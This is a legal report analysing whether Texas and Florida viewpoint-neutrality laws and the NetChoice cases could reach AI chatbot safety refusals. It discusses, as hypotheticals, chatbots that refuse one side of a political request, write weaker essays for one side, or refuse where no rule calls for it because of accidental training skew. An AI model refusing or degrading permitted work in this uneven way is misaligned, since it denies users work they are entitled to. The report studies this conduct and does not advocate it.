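# Viewpoint-neutrality laws and safety refusals by AI chatbots

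## What a chatbot refusal is, and what a viewpoint rule forbids

A viewpoint-neutrality mandate is a legal rule that forbids a private company from treating speech or speakers differently because of the opinion they express. The best-known examples are American laws about social media. A 2021 Texas law, which the Supreme Court considered in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), bars large platforms from "censoring" a user's posts based on viewpoint. Chatbots, which are programs that use a large language model to answer whatever a person types, raise a related problem. The companies that make the main chatbots train them to decline some requests, including some political ones, and these refusals can affect one side of a dispute more than the other.

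In this report, a refusal is any answer that declines all or part of a request. Examples include saying "I can't help with that," changing the subject, and deliberately writing an essay with less substance. A safety refusal is one whose stated reason is to prevent harm, such as violence, self-harm or abuse.

### Where a request can stop

A request to a chatbot can stop at any of four points, and different companies may be responsible for each, though every refusal looks much the same to the user.

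The first is the trained model. Its developer decides which requests the model should decline and trains it to decline them, though the training does not always work as intended. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, ranks instructions in five levels (root, system, developer, user and guideline). Root rules cover matters such as catastrophic risk and direct physical harm, and no customer or user can override them. Guidelines, such as the one against swearing, stop applying when the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the hard safety rule overrides a request for help making a bomb, while a request for a comic roasting generally overrides the lower-ranked rule against abuse.

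OpenAI's rulebook describes how its models are meant to behave, but the company acknowledges that its working models do not fully match it and that training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it. So a model may refuse a request even when no written rule calls for refusal. That complicates any law that depends on a company's reasons, because the written refusal criteria can be neutral while the model's behavior is not.

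A refusal can also result from a business customer's instructions. Many companies rent a model and build their own product on it. OpenAI calls these customers "developers", though most people use that word for the company that trains the model. A bank might tell its assistant to discuss only banking, and the assistant will then decline to write a political essay for reasons unrelated to safety. The Model Spec tells the model to follow such instructions unless they conflict with root or system rules, and it notes that users may not know the instructions exist. OpenAI gives customers this latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too tightly to lose business.

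A filter, which is a program separate from the model, can also stop a request. It checks the user's text before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user does, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. The model may therefore write a complete answer that the user never sees. OpenAI describes monitoring and policy enforcement outside the model as part of a "defense in depth".

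Last, the company can warn a user who breaks the terms of service, or suspend or close the account. This is moderation, meaning action on what users post or on their accounts, and it differs from a refusal to write something. The difference could decide a case, because a statute that forbids a company to ban users for their opinions plainly covers closing an account for that reason, but it may not cover a chatbot's refusal to write an essay while the account stays open.

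### Whom the First Amendment binds

A private company's refusal does not violate the Constitution, whatever the motive, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019; text on FindLaw). A private nonprofit ran Manhattan's public-access television channels and suspended two producers from its services after they made a film criticizing it. The producers sued on free-speech grounds and lost. The Court reasoned that private parties have always provided forums for speech, such as grocery store bulletin boards and open-mic nights at comedy clubs. It reached this result even though the state heavily regulated the channels and the city had chosen the nonprofit to run them.

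The exceptions are narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion* notes that the First Amendment can apply to a private party that exercises a power traditionally reserved to the state or acts as the government's agent. A refusal that officials forced on a developer might therefore raise a constitutional question that a voluntary refusal does not.

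As the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out, the rule that the Constitution binds only government does not stop legislatures from restricting private companies by statute, and Congress does so all the time. *Halleck* left the nonprofit subject to state law, provided that law does not violate a federal statute or the Constitution.

Most of the argument over neutrality laws concerns that proviso. Through a law about refusals, the government tells a private party what to say or carry. Courts have long protected editorial discretion, a publisher's choice of what to include, exclude and rank. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticized them. The same objection applies to must-carry laws, which require a private carrier or publisher to transmit speech it would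 otherwise leave out, and to compelled speech generally. Defenders of such laws often reply that the business resembles a common carrier, such as a telephone company, which must serve everyone on equal terms.

Whether a chatbot's answers count as speech is also disputed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects text that people create with language models, but not the models themselves as speakers.

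Two easily confused questions follow. The first is whether a company refused because of viewpoint, which is the issue under a neutrality statute. The second is whether the statute itself regulates speech in a way the First Amendment forbids. Both use the term "viewpoint," which courts have interpreted almost entirely in cases about government.

### Subject, viewpoint and speaker

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) compares two local sign rules. One town limited "political" signs more tightly than "ideological" ones, and the Supreme Court held its ordinance content-based. Austin put tighter limits on signs advertising something at another location. The Court held that rule neutral on its face because it depended on location, even though an inspector had to read a sign to apply it. A law with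 neutral wording can still be content-based if the legislature passed it out of disagreement with a message.

Subject rules and viewpoint rules both restrict speech based on its content. A subject rule singles out a whole topic, as the town's rule on political signs did, while a viewpoint rule takes a side within a topic. A clear recent example of a viewpoint rule is the Colorado law in the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). It forbade licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a client's identity exploration or assist a gender transition. Eight justices held that the law, as applied to a counselor who only talks with her clients, discriminated by viewpoint. In a concurrence excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard"* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan agreed but added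 that a content-based law that took no side would have posed "a different and more difficult question".

The Colorado law also distinguished between speakers. It bound licensed counselors, but the state conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the same advice. Such a distinction does not always invalidate a law, but Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that it can bring closer review when the different treatment threatens to suppress particular ideas. A neutrality law that covered only the largest chatbot companies would also distinguish between speakers, and its defenders would have to address that concern.

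These labels matter because they usually determine how strictly a court reviews a law. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the federal ban on material support for terrorist groups, even as applied to people who wanted to give such groups training and expert advice. The Court did not itself apply the test to Colorado's ban, but SCOTUSblog read the opinion in that case as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

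Courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws. Such a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In 2025 a federal appeals court applied this test to a Florida law on social media platforms because the law's definitions of a platform and of "addictive features" did not refer to the type of content involved.

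Governments may punish fraud, defamation, obscenity, true threats and speech integral to a crime for their content, but a law that favors one viewpoint within these categories can still face strict scrutiny. Courts are also more lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. This could make it easier to defend a law requiring developers to publish their refusal criteria.

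A challenger can attack a law as a whole or only as it applies to one party. Kaley Chiles, the Colorado counselor, brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that the state could ban physical "conversion" treatments and objected only to the law's effect on her conversations. The trade associations that sued over the Texas statute brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down the law in general. To win a facial challenge on free-speech grounds, a challenger must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. The choice could matter a great deal to a developer, since a neutrality law might be valid for some refusals and invalid for others.

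### Four requests

How these distinctions apply to a chatbot depends on the request. Four examples cover most of the ground:

1. Two users each ask for a persuasive essay on a contested policy. One wants to argue for a ban on semi-automatic rifles, the other against it.
2. A user asks for a news article that presents a false claim of election fraud as true.
3. A user asks for a passage that degrades the members of a religious group.
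4. A user asks for instructions for a violent attack, to be carried out in the name of a political cause.

In the rifle case, a model that writes one essay and declines the other discriminates by viewpoint. A developer could say that arguments against the ban endanger people, but that reason is an opinion on the disputed policy. A model that declines both essays excludes a subject, which a rule against viewpoint discrimination does not forbid. A harder case is a model that writes both essays but makes one noticeably weaker. Proving this partial refusal usually takes a paired-prompt test, in which a tester sends two requests identical except for the side taken and compares the answers.

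Refusing to argue one side of a political issue while arguing the other would also break OpenAI's own rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among those rules a default to present perspectives "from any point of an opinion spectrum" and a ban on targeted manipulation of political views. If a user asked for an essay tuned to the fears of elderly voters in one county, a chatbot could refuse because of the method of persuasion, whichever side the essay supported.

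The refusal to write the election article is, on its face, based on factual accuracy. A developer can say that it would decline a false fraud story about any election, whichever party the story favored. Critics can reply that whoever decides what is false may be biased, and that when most of the false claims in circulation favor one party, an accuracy rule mainly affects that party's supporters. The second reply is weaker if courts judge a company's refusals the way they judge statutes, where they look for a distinction in the text or a discriminatory purpose, and an uneven effect is not enough by itself. It is unclear whether courts would apply that approach under a neutrality law, and much depends on the law's wording.

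Accuracy may not be the only reason for the refusal either. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that a user can override by explicit instruction, so a refusal under its rules would probably have to rest on harm. Its published red lines include manipulation at scale and the erosion of participation in civic processes. A government would also have difficulty requiring the refusal. A story that accuses a named company of rigging the count may be defamation, but falsehood alone does not make speech unprotected. *Same old playbook, new target*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, attacks a New York bill on that ground, because it would fine chatbot providers for "misleading" replies that lead to harm.

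The degrading passage is the most contested of the four. Developers describe the refusal as harm prevention, and a rule against hateful content about protected groups can cover every religion equally. Such a rule still discriminates by viewpoint in the constitutional sense, because it permits praise of a religious group and forbids contempt for it. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a city ordinance against certain "fighting words", including insults based on religion, because the ordinance discriminated by viewpoint. If a neutrality statute uses "viewpoint" in that sense, this ordinary safety refusal probably violates it unless the statute makes an exception. A developer's best answer is that its chatbot refuses to abuse people but not to criticize beliefs. That distinction is real, but users and courts could disagree about how it applies to many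 passages.

The refusal to give the attack instructions is based on likely harm. A tester can check this by removing the political cause and asking again. If the model still refuses, the cause made no difference. This refusal also has the firmest legal support, though the request is usually not a true threat. Under the definition in the ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026), a true threat requires a speaker who means to communicate a serious intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people. The request fits better as speech integral to a crime, which *Chiles* describes as speech with a close causal link to separately unlawful conduct. A plan for a named target very likely qualifies, while general information about explosives might not.

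The dispute begins when a user asks for advocacy rather than instructions. OpenAI's rules also prohibit contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence, which could apply to a recruiting pamphlet or a poem praising an attacker, even though neither contains instructions. In those cases, the cause may be the only difference between a text the model will write and one it will refuse. A model that wrote the poem for one movement's attackers but refused to write it for another's would be discriminating by viewpoint, even if the stated reason was safety.

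## The state laws against viewpoint discrimination, and whether their words cover chatbots

Two state laws and an early version of a third come closest to forbidding refusals like these. Texas and Florida each passed a law in 2021 against "censorship" by large social media companies, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both laws remain in litigation. The Supreme Court returned the cases to the lower courts in 2024, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, a running summary of the Texas case, lists it as ongoing. In March 2025 a Texas legislator introduced HB 149, which would have directly banned political viewpoint discrimination by AI systems, but the Legislature dropped that ban before enacting the bill.

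### Texas HB 20

Two chapters of the Texas codes contain the relevant parts of HB 20. The Texas Legislature's *Social Media Platforms* (2021) defines the services the law regulates, and its *Discourse on Social Media Platforms* (2021) bans viewpoint discrimination on them.

A regulated service is a website or app that is open to the public and lets people create accounts. It must enable "users to communicate with other users for the primary purpose of posting" material such as comments or images, and it must have more than 50 million active users a month in the United States. The definition excludes internet providers and email. It also excludes any service that consists mainly of news, entertainment or other content "preselected by the provider" if its chat or comment features are incidental to that content, such as a newspaper's website with a comment section.

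The largest chatbots are open to the public, offer accounts and probably have enough users, but they do not fit the rest of the definition. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay is communicating with a program, not with another user, because HB 20 defines a user as "a person". Some chatbot apps let people share conversations or chat in groups, but few people would call that the app's primary purpose. The exclusion for preselected content describes chatbots poorly, since a model composes its answer after the question arrives, but a service outside the main definition needs no exclusion.

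The two trade associations challenging the law, NetChoice and CCIA, also read it narrowly. Their *Brief Regarding Texas House Bill 20 (2021) Sections 2 and 7's Scope* (2025) lists eight of their members' services as covered, including Facebook, Reddit, X and YouTube. It does not discuss chatbots, but its argument about search engines applies to them too. A person who types a query into Google posts nothing for other people to see, and neither does a person who types a prompt into ChatGPT.

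The associations benefit from this reading, because their facial challenge is stronger if the law has few applications beyond social media feeds. Still, the reading follows the wording closely. According to the brief, Texas has admitted that the definition contains a primary-purpose requirement, and the state's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the law would not cover an online marketplace like Etsy.

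A chatbot built into a covered platform is a harder case. X includes the chatbot Grok, and Meta has put its own assistant into Facebook and Instagram. HB 20 regulates a website or app as a whole and forbids it to "censor" a user, a user's expression, or a user's ability to receive another person's expression because of viewpoint. "Censor" includes blocking, removing, demoting, or acting to "otherwise discriminate against expression". Expression includes any word or other perceivable communication. A prompt typed to Grok on X is arguably the user's expression, and X would arguably be discriminating against that expression if Grok refused the prompt because of its political viewpoint.

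The opposing argument is that X has not hidden or removed anything. The user can write the essay and post it, and HB 20 would then protect the post. This seems the more natural reading, because nearly every verb in the definition of "censor" describes something a platform does to existing speech. The nearest comparison in the litigation is private messaging on a covered platform. NetChoice and CCIA concede that the ban may apply there, but call the point unclear because the Legislature was concerned with the public square.

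If a court did apply HB 20 to a built-in chatbot, the law's exceptions would protect only some safety refusals. A platform may still censor expression in four cases:

- Federal law specifically authorizes the platform to censor it.
- An organization that works against child sexual exploitation, or protects abuse survivors from harassment, has referred it.
- It directly incites crime, or makes specific threats of violence against people because of a listed trait such as race or religion.
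- It is unlawful, which includes speech that gives rise to a civil claim, such as defamation.

None of these covers insults to a religious group or false but non-defamatory stories about an election. A user could sue for a court order and legal fees, but not for damages, and the platform's terms of service could not waive that right.

HB 20 also contains a true must-carry rule for email. As passed, the act bars an email provider from intentionally impeding another person's message because of its content, not just its viewpoint, with exceptions for such things as malicious code and obscenity. The rule would not help a user whose email program includes an AI writing assistant that declines to draft a campaign letter, because there is no message yet for the provider to impede.

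### Florida SB 7072

Florida's law covers many more companies. The Florida Legislature's codified text, *Unlawful acts and practices by social media platforms* (2023), defines a social media platform as "any information service, system, Internet search engine, or access software provider" that lets multiple users reach a computer server. The company must do business in Florida and have either more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly participants worldwide. The definition does not require users to communicate with each other.

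In Florida, too, the trade associations argued that the law covers only ordinary social media, and they lost. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying the Motions to Dismiss and to Compel Discovery* (2025) concluded that the definition covers almost any service "allowing multiple users to communicate with a given entity" online. The court acknowledged that the law's main targets are social media companies and that many of its provisions make sense only for them. But it read the definition broadly because Florida's drafters had adapted the wording from Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that shields online services from many lawsuits over other people's content, and courts have long read the federal version broadly. The drafters also added search engines. A state senator later proposed limiting the law to public forums where users share content with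 each other, but the House did not accept the change.

On this reading, a large chatbot company is a "social media platform" in Florida because its customers communicate with a given entity over the internet, which is all the court required. The Florida wording also borrows the federal definition of an access software provider, which includes software that filters, picks or digests content.

The law's duties are much narrower than its coverage. It defines "censor" as deleting, restricting, editing or taking similar action against material "posted by a user", or inhibiting the user's contact with other users. It defines "shadow ban" as limiting other users' exposure to a person or a post. A prompt sent privately to a model is hard to describe as a post, and no other user would have seen it. A refusal to write an essay therefore probably falls outside both terms, even though the law covers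 the company.

The law's definition of deplatforming, however, does not depend on posting. It covers deleting or banning a user permanently or for more than 14 days. A chatbot company that bans users would have to publish its standards for doing so, including detailed definitions, and apply them "in a consistent manner among its users". A company might close the accounts of people who repeatedly requested recruiting material for one militia, but only warn those who requested it for a rival militia. A banned user could then sue for up to $100,000 in statutory damages per proven claim, plus actual damages and, in aggravated cases, punitive damages.

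This duty is also weaker than a viewpoint-neutrality mandate because it only requires a company to follow its own published standards. A company could openly adopt a one-sided standard and comply by enforcing it faithfully. Two other provisions give certain speakers special treatment. One forbids a platform to censor or ban a large news organization because of what it publishes, and the other restricts the ranking of posts by or about political candidates. Both were written for feeds and posts, and they barely address answers that a model composes.

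The consistency duty may be struck down anyway. In the same court's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge thought the duty was likely unconstitutionally vague for at least some platforms, because "consistency is often in the eye of the beholder" and a jury could impose severe penalties after comparing two separate decisions. The judge sent the issue to trial with the rest of the case, and the parties are still observing an injunction against the duty. In the Florida Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Amended First Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the state argues that the duty has a clear core and cites testimony from platform employees that users expect companies to apply standards consistently.

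If a court did extend the duty to refusals, it would be harder to apply to chatbots. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a chatbot can refuse a request one day and answer the same request the next, for reasons unrelated to the user. The judge remarked that a decision made entirely by an algorithm programmed in advance would be hard to call inconsistent. That may fairly describe a filter that blocks fixed categories of text, but it does not describe the model.

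### Texas HB 149 as introduced

Texas came closer than any other state to a direct rule on refusals by AI with HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The bill, proposed by state representative Giovanni Capriglione, covered anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, or whose product Texans use. It set no minimum size, so a startup would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

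Proposed section 551.056 contained two bans. Subsection (a) barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally results in political viewpoint discrimination" or otherwise intentionally infringed a person's freedom of association or ability to express opinions freely. Subsection (b) barred "interactive computer services", a term from an existing Texas statute, from using AI to block, restrict or "otherwise discriminate against a user based on the user's political speech", and from altering a user's content to censor it. Subsection (b) applied whether or not a human supervised the AI.

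The bill defined political viewpoint discrimination as an "intentional limitation" on what a person can express or receive, if the limitation is "based solely on the person's political beliefs, opinions, or affiliation". Each part of this definition would have made it harder to prove a case about refusals.

The reference to the person's beliefs is the largest obstacle. HB 20 forbids discrimination based on either the viewpoint in a user's expression or the user's own viewpoint, but this definition mentions only the user's own. A chatbot usually does not know what the user believes. A debate student may ask for an essay against a rifle ban while supporting the ban. A model that refuses to write that essay for anyone treats users of all politics alike, even though it discriminates against one side of the argument. Texas could reply that a request is good evidence of belief, because few people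 ask for political essays they disagree with.

The word "solely" would have been nearly as important. A developer that could show any genuine safety reason for a refusal would have had a second ground for it, and the state would have had to prove that the reason was a pretext.

Intent would have been hard to prove because training can skew a model's refusals by accident, which is not an intentional limitation. The harder case is a developer that runs a paired-prompt test, finds that its model declines one side more often, and releases the model anyway. Texas might call that intentional, and the developer would answer that it knew of the skew but did not aim for it. The bill did not define intent, so courts would have had to decide between the two readings.

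### Whether an answer is "the expression of another person"

HB 20 and HB 149 both protect a person's ability to receive "the expression of another person". A model is not a person under either law, so a refusal falls within this wording only if a court attributes the withheld answer to another person.

The person whose expression the user receives could be the developer. Texas's general rules for interpreting statutes count a corporation as a person, so a court could treat an essay by ChatGPT as OpenAI's expression. But when the model refuses, OpenAI has expressed nothing for the user to receive. On this reading, the law would require the company to speak, which gives it a strong First Amendment objection.

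The phrase fits better when a user asks for something a person has already said. A chatbot that declines to find and summarize a senator's speech because of the senator's party limits access to another person's expression in the ordinary sense. The same applies to refusing a request to quote a party platform or translate a pamphlet. Refusals to relay political speech were therefore more exposed to these laws than refusals to write it.

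The user is the remaining candidate. Someone who plans to publish an essay under their own name may see the model as a writing tool, and a refusal as a limit on their own ability to speak. This reading avoids the "other person" problem because the definition also covered a person's ability to express. But the user can still write the essay or try another chatbot. The bill offered little guidance on whether mere inconvenience is a "limitation", and courts would have had to decide.

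Subsection (b) avoided much of this. It protected a user's political speech without requiring that the user's beliefs be the sole reason for the service's action, and it did not mention another person's expression. A prompt that argues for a position is probably political speech. The ban on altering a user's content also fits one kind of partial refusal unusually well. If a user pastes in an essay for editing, and a system built to tone down one side's arguments returns a weaker version, the service has modified the user's content for a political reason. The main uncertainty is whether a chatbot is an interactive computer service. It probably is, if a court reads the term as broadly as courts do in Section 230.

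### The exceptions and the penalties

Section 551.056 did not apply to five kinds of speech:

- speech that is illegal under federal or state law
- a credible threat of violence, or incitement to imminent lawless action
- obscene material
- unlawful sexual deepfakes
- speech that infringes intellectual property

These five exceptions follow the categories of speech that the law already punishes or restricts, while chatbots decline much that is lawful. The passage degrading a religious group would usually have fallen outside all of them. So would the false election story, unless it defamed someone. Even then the exception was less certain than in HB 20, which expressly treats speech that gives rise to a civil claim as unlawful, because HB 149 referred only to speech that "is illegal". A pamphlet that praised a past attack would rarely incite *imminent* lawless action, so an exception would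 rarely have covered a refusal to write it. No exception covered a refusal to write persuasion tuned to the fears of particular voters.

Refusals to give attack instructions fit the exceptions better, since giving such instructions to someone who plans an attack is often a crime. But the exceptions applied to "speech", and when a model refuses, no such speech is produced. A developer relying on an exception would have had to argue that the answer would have been illegal if the model had written it, often without knowing what the user meant to do with it.

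None of this would have mattered unless the state first proved intent. A developer with a sincere safety reason for a refusal would have mainly argued that the refusal was not political. The exceptions would have mattered most for refusals that depended on which cause was involved, as with the poem praising an attacker.

Only the attorney general could have enforced the ban. He would have had to notify the company at least 60 days before suing, and could not have sued if the company fixed the problem and documented the fix in that time. Each violation left uncured after that would have carried a fine of $10,000 to $12,000, each one that could not be cured $80,000 to $200,000, and each continuing one $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The bill did not define what counted as a single violation. If every refused prompt counted separately, the developer of a popular chatbot could have faced very large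 fines. A developer would have had a defense if it found a violation through user feedback or its own testing and then cured it, which would have given developers a reason to run regular paired-prompt tests.

The bill also had a general clause that might have undone much of the ban. It would have barred courts from reading the chapter to impose a requirement that harms anyone's rights, "including the right of free speech". A developer would have argued that an order to write an essay harms its right of free speech.

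### From viewpoint discrimination to "sole intent"

The ban on political viewpoint discrimination in Texas's HB 149 did not last long. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority*, a bill analysis, lists the ban among the prohibitions in the version first filed, which it calls "far-reaching and prescriptive". According to the Texas Legislature's *Summary of Committee Action* (2025), a House committee heard the bill on March 26 and approved a substitute on April 2. Later that month, a House floor amendment struck a little over a page of the committee's version and inserted a single sentence headed "Constitutional protection".

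That sentence remained in the enacted law as section 552.055 of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the sole intent" that the system impair a person's rights under the United States Constitution. The section also bars courts from using it to create or expand any constitutional right.

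Very few refusals could violate this rule. Developers of general chatbots always have some purpose besides impairing rights, such as selling subscriptions, so they lack the *sole* intent the rule requires. Under *Halleck*, a user also has no constitutional right to an essay from a private company's chatbot, and the bar on expanding rights prevents a court from creating one. The rule might instead apply to a system built for a government agency to identify and punish critics.

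Another enacted section, 552.056, comes slightly closer. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The protected classes include religion but do not expressly include political party. A chatbot designed to refuse service to members of one faith might violate the section if existing civil rights law already forbade such a refusal. An uneven effect alone is not enough to prove intent.

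The enacted chapter could still cause developers some inconvenience, because the attorney general may demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards after a single complaint alleging a violation. A complaint about political refusals could prompt such a demand even if it was unlikely to lead to a penalty. The fines and the notice period are close to those in the original bill, and the clause protecting free speech remains.

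### Other state bills

No state appears to have enacted a law in 2025 or 2026 that forbids chatbots to refuse requests because of viewpoint. The most relevant other Texas proposal, SB 1626 of 2025, would have made HB 20 even less likely to cover chatbots. Its sponsor, state senator Bryan Hughes, included a finding that people had "misunderstood" HB 20 to apply too broadly. The bill would have raised the size threshold to 65 million users and exempted any service "not primarily providing transmission of users' expression". A chatbot that composes its own answers would almost certainly have been exempt. Users of the platforms still covered could have claimed $100,000 in damages if a platform censored their expression and $1,000 if it kept them from receiving someone else's. The Texas codes still contain HB 20's 2021 wording.

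### The four requests under each text

The table assumes that the chatbot declines to write the text but leaves the user's account open. The HB 20 column applies only to chatbots built into a covered platform, because the law does not cover standalone chatbots.

| Refused request | HB 20 (built-in chatbot) | SB 7072 | HB 149 as introduced | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on one side of the rifle debate, when the model writes the other | Arguable violation, but the platform removed nothing | Not covered, because the user posted nothing | The state's best case, if it could prove intent | Not covered, because no constitutional right is involved |
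| News article presenting a false fraud claim as true | Arguable, but the developer can cite accuracy; no exception unless the story is unlawful | Not covered | No exception unless the story is illegal; the developer can cite accuracy | Not covered |
| Passage degrading a religious group | Arguable; the exception for threats does not extend to insults | Not covered, though a ban for repeated requests would have to follow published standards | Usually no exception; exposed if the passage counts as political | Not covered, unless the developer unlawfully refuses users because of their religion |
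| Instructions for a politically motivated attack | Very likely permitted, as unlawful expression or because the reason is harm | Not covered | Very likely permitted, because the reason is harm and the instructions are often illegal | Not covered |

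## What the NetChoice cases decided and left open

The lawsuits over Texas's HB 20 and Florida's SB 7072 have run for more than five years, and neither appears to have reached a final judgment. But they have produced the most important judicial statements so far about rules against viewpoint discrimination by private online services. Lawyers on both sides of any future law about chatbot refusals will rely largely on those statements.

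### Two injunctions and two opposite appeals rulings

The trade associations NetChoice and CCIA sued in Florida in May 2021 and in Texas that September. In each state, a federal trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, blocking the law while the case proceeded, one day before it was due to take effect. According to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Florida's 'deplatforming' statute suffers early setback in federal court*, Judge Robert Hinkle refrained from asking Florida's lawyer whether he had "ever dealt with a statute that's more poorly drafted." In Texas, People Newspapers reported, Judge Robert Pitman found that the covered platforms "exercise editorial discretion" over what they carry. He rejected the state's argument that they are common carriers and called parts of the law "prohibitively vague".

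The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld most of Hinkle's injunction in May 2022. It reasoned that a platform removing a post acts on its own views about which speech is valuable, and that a state has no legitimate interest in correcting private "censorship" by tilting public debate. It therefore concluded that the moderation rules would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. The court also thought that explaining each removal would be too burdensome for companies that make millions of such decisions a day. It let stand three lighter disclosure duties, which require platforms to publish their moderation standards, give notice of changes to them, and tell users how many people have viewed their posts.

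The duty to publish standards would probably apply to a chatbot company in Florida, and it has fared better in court than the rest of the law. When the associations asked Hinkle in 2026 to rule for them without a trial, they left that duty out of their free-speech motions.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reached the opposite result. In May 2022 it let HB 20 take effect through an order that CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* describes as one sentence long and unexplained. The Supreme Court blocked the law again within three weeks. That September a divided Fifth Circuit panel ruled for Texas on every point. It held that content moderation is "not speech" and likened platforms to conduits that carry other people's information. It added that even if moderation were speech, Texas could regulate it to protect "a diversity of ideas". The panel also upheld the requirement to explain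 removals, reasoning that platforms would only have to "scale up" a complaint process they already ran.

If that view had prevailed, a chatbot developer would have been unlikely to succeed in defending a refusal as an editorial choice, at least in the Fifth Circuit's three states. The Supreme Court took both cases to resolve the conflict.

### The holding in *Moody*

On July 1, 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, all nine Supreme Court justices voted to vacate both appeals rulings and send the cases back. They did so on grounds that Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion describes as "separate from the First Amendment merits", not because either court had been wrong about moderation.

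The associations had brought facial challenges, but everyone had argued the cases as if the laws applied only to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. A court hearing a facial challenge must work out everything the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the legitimate ones. Neither appeals court had done this.

The majority noted, for example, that the lower courts had not established whether the laws affected how Gmail filters messages, how Etsy displays customer reviews or how Venmo handles payments between friends. Texas's lawyer could not say how far beyond Facebook and YouTube the state's law reached. The First Amendment analysis might also differ between Facebook's direct messages and its News Feed, because a company that merely transmits a private message may not be expressing anything.

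A neutrality law that covered only chatbots would avoid some of this trouble, since courts would have fewer kinds of services to sort through. They would still have to consider each function separately, because a developer's claim to editorial discretion may vary in strength depending on whether the chatbot is writing an essay, translating a pamphlet or summarizing a senator's speech.

### What five justices said about feeds

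Kagan went further because she expected the Fifth Circuit to repeat its errors if the Court said nothing about them. Her opinion explains why HB 20 would probably be unconstitutional as applied to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined all of it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the review of earlier cases but not the application to HB 20, so that part has five votes.

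A company that selects and arranges other people's speech creates an expressive product of its own, as a newspaper editor or a parade organizer does, and a law that forces it to include unwanted speech changes that product. The government needs a good reason for that interference, and wanting a better balance of opinion is not one. The majority thought it was plain from the start that Texas aimed to change the mix of views on the platforms, which officials believed was skewed against conservatives. Because that interest is related to suppressing expression, the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so the justices did not need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied.

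Texas said its goal was to prevent "viewpoint discrimination". Kagan answered that the Court uses that phrase for what governments may not do. Texas used it to mean that private companies could not decide which views to convey. This passage is probably the most damaging for anyone drafting a neutrality law about chatbots, because most such bills would use the same phrase in their title or findings.

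Two of the majority's answers to the Fifth Circuit also apply well to refusals. The Fifth Circuit had argued that the platforms could hardly claim to be editing when they accept nearly every post. The majority replied that excluding a few messages is as much an editorial choice as including a few, and noted that Facebook had removed more than 25 million pieces of "hate speech content" from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021. Chatbots likewise answer most requests and decline a small share. The Fifth Circuit had also argued that no one would mistake a user's post for the platform's own opinion. The majority replied that a compiler's protection had never depended on the risk of such a mistake. A developer could make the same reply to the argument that nobody takes an essay written on request for the company's own view.

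The majority also listed views that HB 20 would stop the platforms from disfavoring, including support for Nazi ideology, advocacy of terrorism, encouragement of teenage suicide and false claims of election fraud. Much of that list would fit in a chatbot's refusal criteria. Kagan said her point was that the law would override the platforms' choices about what to convey, not that the resulting feed would be worse.

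According to a footnote, Texas's lawyer told the justices that HB 20 would allow a platform to remove all posts about Al-Qaeda, but not to remove only the favorable ones. A chatbot developer could comply with a similar rule by having the chatbot refuse to write either a pamphlet praising the group or an essay condemning it. These refusals would be viewpoint-neutral, but they would make the chatbot less useful to a student writing about terrorism and would not produce any more speech for the law's supporters.

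The majority concluded from an incomplete record that Texas was "not likely to succeed", and said it was not addressing the laws' other applications. It considered only HB 20's ban on censoring a user's expression, because the Fifth Circuit had not focused on the separate ban on censoring people for their viewpoints. *Moody* therefore gives less direct support to a company that closes accounts over political opinions than to one that removes posts.

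### The dispute over whether that reasoning binds

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed that the cases had to go back to the lower courts but joined no part of the majority opinion. He argued that its only binding holding was that the associations had not yet proved the laws facially unconstitutional. On this view, the discussion of Facebook and YouTube is dicta, remarks that were not needed to decide the case and that lower courts need not follow. He also objected that the majority had passed over the states' common-carrier argument. AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024) says that his opinion and Thomas's separate one sometimes "read more like dissents".

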